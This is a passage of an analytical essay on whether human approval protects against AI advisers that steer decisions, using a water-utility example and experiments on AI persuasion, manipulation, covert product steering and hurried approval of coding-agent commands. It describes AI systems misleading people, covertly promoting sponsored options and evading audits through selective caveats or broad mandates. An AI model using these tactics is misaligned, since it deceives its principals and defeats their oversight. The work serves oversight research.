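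People who regard agreement as a safeguard argue that an adviser caught in a lie loses credibility for its later claims. In the quiz, that happened within ten questions. But Claude was wrong half the time, and the quiz takers could catch it only when they already knew the answer. The director may be unable to catch a false forecast about drought until the drought comes.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. It had no clear advantage over the human persuaders from the first study when it argued for right answers, but it was better at misleading people. When it misled them, their accuracy was 17.5 points lower than that of people working alone. The comparison with human persuaders is weaker here because the two groups took part in different studies.

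Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's advantage came partly from sounding certain, since it used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than people did. Hackenburg and colleagues' data did not support this explanation. Their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans, and controlling for the difference did not reduce the AI's lead. If an adviser can persuade while sounding moderate, the director cannot protect herself just by distrusting overconfident language.

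### From opinions to actions

Approving a plan is an action, and people may say they agree with something without being willing to act on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

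Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI increased both the share of people who gave and the average amount they gave. This weakens the argument that an adviser without money, friendship or a human face has little influence, at least over decisions that cost a pound. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI changed what people bought and whether they signed petitions.

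The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments to rate the same proposals again, and 2,782 did so, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's influence nor the canvassers' was detectable. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

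Fading protects people more when they decide long after the conversation. A voter who talks to a chatbot in January and votes in October has probably lost most of the effect by then. The director may approve the closure on the afternoon she talks to the adviser, and an obedient executor would start work as soon as she did, so the authority may have dismantled the works by the time her opinion drifts back. Requiring her to confirm an irreversible decision some months later would let much of the effect wear off, but only if the adviser did not talk to her again in the meantime. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

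### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Hackenburg and colleagues measured all kinds of persuasion, including legitimate argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for persuasion that gets around people's reasoning. The researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented health supplements.

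A third of the participants read a set of one-sided cards. Another third talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer the risky fund, and was told not to deceive them or invent facts. The remaining third talked to the AI when it had the same kind of goal but was explicitly told to use manipulative techniques. The table gives the share of people who started on the other side and switched, calculated from the numbers Akbulut and colleagues report.

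| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also had another AI count how often the adviser used any of eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and casting doubt on other sources of information. The adviser used at least one technique in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. Yet it converted 49% of opponents with those instructions and 46% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. On finance, the conversion rates were also too close to tell apart, although the manipulative version was somewhat better at strengthening views that people already held. Instructions to manipulate clearly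 won more converts only on health.

Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since people changed their minds less often in conversations where the AI used them. They changed their minds more often when the AI blamed a group of outsiders or cast doubt on what other people and institutions said. These correlations are weak, and the researchers did not adjust for the number they tested. Still, the second pattern resembles the story in which the adviser turns the director against her chief engineer.

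Most of the effect in policy and finance thus came from giving the adviser a goal. A vendor could forbid its adviser to lie to, frighten or flatter the director and still give it a reason to prefer plans that sell pumps. Based on these figures, she would be nearly as likely to accept such a plan as she would be without the ban. Counting manipulative phrases in the adviser's messages would not show how much it had influenced her either.

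The AI changed people's actions less than their opinions. In the finance experiment, 60 to 62% of those who talked to the AI staked bonus money on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. People who discussed policy with the AI were somewhat more willing to sign a petition, but not clearly more willing to donate. On health, neither version of the AI measurably changed what people did.

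Of the three tasks, dividing money between a safe and a risky fund is closest to the director's choice about the eastern works, and the AI did best on it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with technical details more than static cards did. If so, the advantage would carry over to the director's decision, which involves demand forecasts and pump curves. But they also warn that results from one subject do not predict results in another. On health, participants rated the AI as less knowledgeable and more repetitive, and the cards, written as reviews by other consumers, were unusually effective. India's results also differed from those of Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

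The cards were themselves biased, so the table measures how much a conversation adds to their effect. It does not compare the AI with a balanced account or with a human persuader. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and nobody could be harmed by choosing badly.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, somebody told the AI which way to influence people. The director's adviser may have no such instructions. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined what models do when people ask them for information or advice. They took 40 questions from four Reddit forums, about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. They generated 6,000 conversations with five models, using AI to play the user as well. For comparison, they explicitly instructed the models to be persuasive in some of the conversations.

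Without such instructions, the models used at least one recognised persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same questions. The models mostly appealed to logic (69% of replies), while people relied more on negative emotions and personal stories.

The first figure is less alarming than it looks because an appeal to logic counts as a technique. Any reply that gives a reason for its advice therefore qualifies, and the director would want reasons. The users were simulated, and another AI did most of the labelling. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that the presence of a technique does not show that a message persuades anybody. The audit does establish that people who ask these models for advice almost never get bare information, even when nobody intends to influence them. About a third of the replies framed the matter in a particular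 light.

Instructions to persuade increased the models' use of framing by 18 percentage points and cut the share of replies that encouraged reflection on the question from about 21% to under 4%. An adviser that never invites the director to think a decision over might therefore have been instructed to win her agreement. This is weak evidence, because about four in five ordinary replies also contain no such invitation.

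### How a director differs from the people in the experiments

Nearly all the evidence comes from paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a few minutes about something that hardly affected them. The director has staff, professional knowledge and responsibility for the outcome, and she may consult the same adviser for years. Some of these differences probably make her harder to influence than the volunteers, and others easier.

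Her staff may be her greatest advantage over the volunteers, who heard from one persuader and had nobody to consult. She can ask her chief engineer whether the western works would survive a drought. An opposing view should weaken the persuasive effect, though less if the engineer relies on the same AI. None of these experiments measured the size of that reduction.

Knowing the subject seems to help people resist an AI's persuasion, but not greatly. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups were ordinary members of the public, so the difference may understate the effect of twenty years in water supply. But the director may spot a faulty pressure calculation at once and still be no better than anyone else at judging a forecast of energy prices.

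Higher stakes could make people either harder or easier to persuade. Someone who will answer for a water shortage has more reason to think carefully than someone giving an opinion on railway policy, but Claude misled many of the quiz takers even though they had money at stake. Liu and colleagues point out that people lose nothing by changing their minds about a trivia question, and that they hold more firmly to beliefs that matter to them. A director who has publicly defended the eastern works would be difficult to persuade, while one who has promised the board a lower energy bill might need very little persuading.

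The volunteers had no history with their persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, which would favour the chief engineer. But an adviser that has been right for two years also becomes familiar and trusted. That trust could add to the effects found in these experiments, or lead the director simply to defer. The quiz shows that trust can also fall quickly when people catch an AI in an error, so much depends on how often the director can check its advice.

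The director's exposure also differs from the participants'. The researchers paid people to stay in conversations that usually lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and most people would not give an unknown chatbot that much attention. The director willingly gives her adviser that attention because it is useful to her. If she consults it for a quarter of an hour every working day, she has more than 200 such conversations a year. Unlike the participants in the debating experiments, she knows that she is talking to an AI. This may not protect her, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

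The AI systems in these experiments also had a much harder task in one respect, because each had a single conversation to change a stranger's mind on a subject that somebody else had chosen. An adviser with aims of its own could raise the closure in a week when the energy bill had just arrived and the chief engineer was on leave, and could try again in the spring if the director refused.

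## How carefully people review advice, and how much time that buys

In the debating experiments, a conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI was enough to change people's opinions. So if obedience slows an adviser down, the delay has to come from the time the principal spends checking a recommendation before she agrees to it. She can shorten that time whenever she likes, but then her agreement protects her less.

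### What fits into a day

Suppose the director spends her whole working day, 480 minutes, on the adviser's recommendations. If there are 40, she has 12 minutes for each, enough to read the case, look up a pressure record and call an engineer. If there are 400, she has 1.2 minutes for each and can do little more than read the case.

| Recommendations a day | Minutes for each | Share she could check for 12 minutes | People needed to check them all for 12 minutes |
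|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 10% | 10 |

An AI adviser can write 400 recommendations a day almost as easily as 40. A reviewer at a utility who spent 12 minutes on each could check only 40 in an eight-hour day. She would fall behind by 360 a day, and many of the recommendations would be out of date before she reached them. The utility could hire nine more reviewers to keep up, but another utility that approved everything at a glance would save their salaries.

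Doctors work at roughly the slower pace. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, some with a language model and some with only their usual reference sources. The median time was about nine minutes a case in both groups, which would allow a little over 50 cases in 480 minutes. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' scores, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took longer. Careful review of a good adviser can therefore take time without improving on its advice, which gives people a reason to stop reviewing carefully.

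The director might instead check 40 of the 400 recommendations at random and approve the rest unread. This works fairly well against an adviser that often gives bad advice. If ten of the day's recommendations are bad, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. But an adviser that uses its influence only on the eastern works needs just one bad recommendation, and she has a 10% chance of finding it.

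She would do better to sort them by how hard they are to undo. If four of the 400 were hard to undo, she could spend an hour on each and still have about 36 seconds for each of the others. But somebody other than the adviser has to do the sorting, because an adviser steering her toward the closure could list it among the pump schedules, where it would get only seconds of review.

### What software developers let through

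The best evidence on rapid review comes from programmers. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, proposes commands and waits for the user's approval before running them on the user's computer. The user is the principal, and the agent is both adviser and executor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, and users approve 97% of the prompts.

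That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly all the commands were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 1.2 minutes each, the director would reach her fiftieth recommendation in an hour.

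Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same 1,053 commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, the testers added little to the automatic check, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed.

An automatic check of this kind could not replace the director's judgment. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive, aimed outside the user's own systems or different from what the user asked for. It might stop an executor that began to drain a reservoir without orders. But if the adviser has talked the director into ordering the closure, the check would find no departure from her request. At most, it could ask her to confirm an irreversible step, and she would probably say yes.

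Users review larger questions more carefully. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39% of the time. Some presumably reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but even they must be reading it.

People also let agents run without step-by-step approval more often as they gain experience. In a 2026 Anthropic study of its agents, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

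Watching an agent is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, but it means stepping in after the agent has started. Among customers who build directly on Anthropic's models, 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Claude Code stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). This resembles Herd's idea of an AI that checks before it acts. But a principal who reviews only what the agent brings to her lets it choose both when she decides and which options she sees.

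### One broad mandate or many approvals

The more each instruction covers, the less often the adviser has to win the director's agreement. If every valve change needs her approval, an adviser trying to run the network its own way must persuade her many times, and she has many chances to notice the pattern. If the adviser persuades her to tell the executor to run the network using its own judgment, it has to succeed only once. The executor is still obedient afterwards, because almost anything it does with the valves falls within that instruction.

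According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so developers can choose how much a capable agent may do without asking. The director makes a similar choice each time she words an instruction.

Requiring more approvals protects her only if she gives each one some attention. Suppose the adviser splits the closure of the eastern works into 12 steps, such as rerouting a main or moving staff to the west, and she could stop the closure by refusing any one of them.

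- If she reviews each step carefully and has an even chance of seeing where it leads, all 12 get through about once in 4,000 attempts (0.5 to the power of 12).
- If she is as tired as the testers after 50 prompts and catches only 5%, all 12 get through 54% of the time.
- If she sees the whole closure as one plan and has an even chance of spotting the problem, it gets through 50% of the time.

Twelve hurried approvals therefore give slightly less protection than one careful one. The figure for the hurried approvals also assumes that each review is an independent chance to notice a problem. A director who trusted the adviser at the first step will probably still trust it at the twelfth, and a single step may look harmless. She is likely to be safest approving plans large enough for her to see their purpose and small enough to leave the next decision to her.

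Users often give broad permissions in a form that looks narrow. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and a further 43% allowed programs in languages such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything on the computer, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to general permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

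At the water authority, an order to keep energy costs below a target might work like the Python rule. An executor that took this apparent budget limit literally might shut the eastern works to meet it. Herd's ideal executor would ask first. The director can also give each mandate an end date, so the adviser needs her agreement again every month, but she may start renewing mandates as automatically as the users clicked through their prompts.

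### Professionals who receive wrong advice

The director knows her field, so paid testers working on a practice project may be a poor guide to how she would behave. Doctors are a closer comparison. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology were given 16 questions each. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

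The doctors adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Whether they resisted wrong advice depended heavily on its sources. Chanda and colleagues had the doctors judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the doctors judged that none of its sources supported it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did, they kept their correct answer in 8 of 23.

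These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, so convincing sources may have come with harder questions. Still, the doctors were reading the evidence, as a careful reviewer should, but the AI had chosen it. The director is in the same position if she reads only the reports that her adviser cites. She would learn more from a report that her chief engineer picked.

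Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions to one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 14 points lower with flawed advice. Both groups could consult ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

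In an older experiment, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up 27 radiologists' trust before misleading them. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists got 82.3% of ratings right when the suggestion was correct but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. This took only ten correct suggestions to set up, compared with the forty good recommendations that the adviser in the earlier example gave before the one that served its goal.

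*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. The director would therefore be more likely to question a pressure reading than a ten-year demand forecast, and the case for closing the works depends mostly on the forecast.

Professionals do not always adopt what an AI gives them. In a trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. The doctors could also question the patients themselves, which gave them information the chatbot did not control. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an open-source maintainer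 refused harmful code that an AI agent was pressing for, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

### Advice that people followed and regretted

Experiments cannot show how often people let an AI decide for them in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

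They rated how far a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. The potential to distort the user's picture of reality was severe in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer still. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

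These figures measure potential, and in most conversations the researchers could not see what the person did next. In 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,500, they found signs that someone had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached, and often regretted it at once, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The count includes only people who expressed regret in the same conversation, so it is probably an underestimate.

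Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The thumbs-up share was well below average where people had acted on the advice and regretted it, but above average where they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

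A principal's satisfaction is thus weak evidence that her adviser serves her. These users became unhappy when they noticed the harm, but most of those who had come to hold a false belief did not notice. If the closure of the eastern works was based on a false forecast, the director could rate the adviser highly until the next drought exposed the error.

Ratings of this kind could also teach advisers to take over people's decisions, since developers train models partly on what users like. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers according to what people are likely to prefer. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did little to raise or lower how often the chatbot took over the user's judgment.

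Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since a patient may sensibly follow a doctor. Most of the recorded regret concerned personal messages, so these rates are weak evidence of how often managers regret their decisions. But the people who sent the messages would have lost almost nothing by waiting an hour, and many of them seem to have needed only a moment to see their mistake.

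### When the instruction can still be reversed

Reviewing a decision helps only if the decision has not yet done its damage. The same is true when persuasion fades, as it did in the debating experiments. A director who loses her enthusiasm for a new pump schedule can restore the old one the same day, but she cannot bring back a treatment works that the executor has dismantled.

The effect in those experiments fell to about a seventh of its original size within 5 to 10 months. If it faded at a steady rate, it halved every two to four months. If dismantling the works took six weeks, roughly 60 to 75% of the adviser's influence would remain at the end. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured opinions again only once, and most of the effect may have disappeared in the first few weeks.

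Fading also changes the outcome only if the director reconsiders her instruction. Even if her opinion drifts back on its own, the instruction stays in force until she withdraws it, and an obedient executor keeps carrying it out. If she has moved on to other business, the executor will finish closing works that she would no longer vote to close.

A waiting period deals with both problems, and the decisions that need it most lose the least from the delay. If the gain of 1 from a successful closure in the drought example comes from savings spread evenly over ten years, waiting three months gives up only 0.025 of it. The same delay would make a recommendation about tonight's pump speeds worthless, but a bad pump speed is easy to correct tomorrow. The exception is a real emergency, when delay is dangerous, and an adviser can claim an emergency to get a quick decision.

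The director can use the executor's obedience to enforce the wait. Long before anyone proposes a closure, she could give the executor a written list of irreversible actions and order it not to start any of them until 90 days after she approves that action, and then only if she confirms her approval. An obedient executor would wait even if she became impatient, unless she withdrew the rule. To avoid the wait, the adviser would also have to persuade her to withdraw the rule, so she might let the board, which does not talk to the adviser every day, block the withdrawal.

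## Whether a record of the advice exposes steering

A 90-day wait before an irreversible action gives somebody time to review the files. The files expose steering only if they contain the advice, somebody reads them, and the reader can tell steering from honest advice.

An adviser that works by text leaves a transcript, but the transcript holds only what the adviser told the director. It leaves out any hidden instructions that the pump seller wrote into the product and any reports that the adviser read but did not mention. If she talks to the adviser by voice, there may be no transcript at all.

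Reading the files used to be expensive, but Anthropic's researchers had AI models go through 1.5 million conversations, so a utility could use AI to read a year of recommendations in a day. However, the director has little reason to commission an audit of advice she is happy with, and the vendor has even less.

Recognising steering is the hardest part. Suppose the adviser gives five reasons for closing the eastern works: it is old, it costs more per litre than the western works, its roof needs replacing, demand in the east has fallen for three years, and the western works has spare capacity in an average year. All five are true, but the adviser left out that the western works failed in the last drought. Even an auditor who finds the omission cannot be sure what caused it, because an honest adviser that underrated the drought could have written the same page. Checking for lies would not help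 here, and people are poor at it anyway. Participants in the debating experiments hardly noticed which persuaders made more false claims.

### What the law requires organisations to keep

The European Union's AI Act has rules about records and about relying too much on AI, but they cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and have competent people oversee the systems, according to *Article 26*, the European Commission's summary of their duties. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

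None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which deals with products already subject to EU safety legislation.

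The water authority's adviser might fall outside the rules even then. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the term "safety component". Under its recitals, a system counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and systems meant solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient do not count. An adviser sold as a way to cut energy bills could therefore fall outside the high-risk class, while the system that doses the chlorine might fall inside it. The authority would then have to log how its valves operate but not the advice that led the director to close them.

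Even a high-risk adviser would not necessarily leave a useful record. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act prescribes no format or particular fields for the logs. A log of recommendations and approvals might show that the director had deferred to the adviser, but not what the adviser had left out. The authority might also delete the logs after the six-month minimum retention period, long before a drought exposed a bad forecast.

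Rules on investment advice come closer to what an auditor of the director's adviser would want. Under the EU's MiFID II directive, investment firms must record telephone calls and electronic messages about clients' orders and keep the records for at least five years. A firm that advises a retail client must also give the client a written statement of the advice and how it suits the client's needs. Help Net Security notes that financial firms can keep their AI logs with their existing regulatory paperwork. A written statement of reasons is more informative than a log of events, but the firm writes it, so the statement can be as selective as the advice.

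### Steering people towards sponsored books

Researchers can test directly whether the person being advised recognises steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book they expected to receive afterwards from a catalogue of 5,495. The software marked a random fifth of the books it showed each person as sponsored, so those books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

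Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others chatted with one of five AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the mildest chat version, the model suggested sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In another, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. A third version added a "Sponsored" label to each of those books and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In the covert version, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

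| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Kept the book instead of $1, before and after learning of the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, listed first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1%, then 31.8% |
| Chat, listed first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3%, then 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
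| Chat, covert persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Just listing those books first changed little, in either search or chat. Telling the model to argue for them nearly tripled the rate compared with search, and none of the five models was reliably more persuasive than the others.

The label and the warning together lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The data are also consistent with a reduction of up to 15 points, so the experiment does not show that labels are useless. The researchers ran the labelled and covert versions about two weeks after the others, so comparisons with the unlabelled version are slightly less secure. Still, more than half of the people who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, and could see which ones, chose one of them. Six in ten of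 this group reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the label as a fact about the book without applying it to the chatbot's arguments.

Covert persuasion worked less well than open persuasion but still doubled the rate expected by chance. Only 14.6% of the people exposed to it reported any bias, compared with 11.7% and 10.7% when the system had argued for nothing, and that difference could be chance. If the water authority surveyed its managers about whether the adviser seemed biased, a complaint would therefore be almost as likely under neutral advice as under covert steering. A few people did notice the steering. Among those who reported bias, 68% of the books they named in the covert version were sponsored, compared with 24% in the search version, which is close to what guessing would produce.

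Learning about the steering changed few decisions. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the covert group, about 154 of 403 people had kept their book the first time. After the explanation, 24 of them switched to the dollar, and three people who had taken the dollar switched to the book.

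Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the models had created real conviction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. About six in ten people in the covert group had chosen an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider, so the share of steered people who changed their minds may have been higher than one in six. A steered person may also have been content with the book, since all the titles came from lists of readers' favourites. Likewise, if an audit told the director only that her adviser had favoured the closure, she might still think it was a good idea. She would also need to learn that the western works could not cope with a drought.

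### What the transcripts contain

The models could usually promote sponsored books without lying. False claims in a book's favour appeared only three percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Plausible claims that nobody could check against the catalogue, such as one about a book's cultural importance, appeared 43 points more often. An auditor looking for lies would have found very little, and one who treated every unverifiable claim as suspicious would have spent most of their time on harmless praise.

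The steering depended more on how the models treated the unsponsored books. When told to persuade, the models attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and they gave unsponsored books flat, brief descriptions 42 points more often. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this unequal treatment. The researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so the models may have used them more on people who were already easy to persuade. In the covert version, the gap in flat descriptions shrank to 8 points, but the gap in caveats was still 38 points.

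A caveat about a book is often fair, and someone who read a single conversation would see an adviser with reservations about some titles. The equivalent for the eastern works would be a page on the risks of keeping it open and one sentence on the risks of closing it, and every risk mentioned could be real.

The pattern was clear across many conversations. Three AI models coded all 1,207 conversations in which a model was told to persuade, and they matched the researchers' judgments about as closely as the researchers matched each other. Even a word count would have been informative. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books under open persuasion and 29 words longer under covert persuasion, but about the same length when the model had no goal. The researchers could see this because they knew which books were sponsored. An auditor who did not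 know would have to work out which products the adviser favoured before comparing descriptions.

### Many choices and one choice

Even without reading the conversations, an auditor could detect the covert steering from the choices. Suppose the adviser always offers five options, it favours one of them, and the auditor knows which. Honest advice would lead to that option 20% of the time and covert steering 40.7% of the time. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest adviser and an 80% chance of catching a steering one. The usual normal approximation gives the number of choices needed:

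n = ((1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842 × √(0.407 × 0.593)) ÷ (0.407 − 0.2))² ≈ 27

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false accusation and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. An exact calculation would require a few more choices. If an adviser steered every pump purchase at the water authority this strongly, the steering would be detectable within about 30 purchases, although hardly any individual buyer would have noticed it.

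The number of choices needed rises quickly in harder cases. An auditor who suspects that the adviser favours one of five suppliers, but doesn't know which, has to test all five and use a stricter standard for each, which takes about 43 choices. If the adviser raises the favoured option's share only from 20% to 25%, it takes more than 400.

A more serious difficulty is that the auditor needs to know what honest advice would have produced. The researchers knew this in the experiment because they had assigned the sponsorships at random. In an actual market, the pump seller's products might be the best choice 20% or 40% of the time. An auditor who could not narrow this down could not tell a rate of 40.7% from honest advice, however many purchases there were.

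US stock analysts left this kind of record in the 1990s. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites a count in which their "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and 50 to 1 at the end. Many of the analysts' employers were seeking business from the companies they rated. A boom might justify some of the increase, but it is hard to believe that 50 shares were worth buying for each one worth selling. The published record still did little to help people decide about a single company. Less than a month before the energy firm Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it recommended buying its shares.

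The director will decide only once whether to close the eastern works. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that her adviser is covertly steering her, and it then recommends the option a steering adviser would favour. If the percentages from the book experiment applied, a steering adviser would be about twice as likely as an honest one to make that recommendation. Her suspicion should then rise to just under 10%, which gives her little to act on. Testing the adviser's purchasing record would not expose it either if it had been honest about everything except the closure.

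Two methods could supply some of the missing comparisons. A regulator could collect the advice that many utilities received about closures and look for a bias that no single utility could detect, although it would still have to estimate how many of those closures were justified. The authority could also rerun the adviser on altered copies of its case, for example with the vendor standing to gain from keeping the eastern works open, and see whether the recommendation changed. It would need the same version of the model and the vendor's hidden instructions, which ordinary transcripts do not contain. The adviser might also detect the test.

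### Declaring the conflict of interest

If the adviser's file stated whom the vendor worked for and what it stood to gain, an auditor would know what to look for and the director might be more wary. But research on human advisers suggests that disclosing this can make the advice worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), the journal article that preceded the dissertation, reports an experiment in which 147 students estimated the value of jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Some of the students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The rest saw it for about ten seconds from about a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down an estimate. They earned more the closer their estimate was to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In half of the groups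 where the adviser gained from a high estimate, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator so.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Declared conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

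Declaring the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators trusted the advice less, but the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by only about $2.50. Their average estimate came close to the true value, but individual estimates were further off. The estimators earned less and the advisers earned more.

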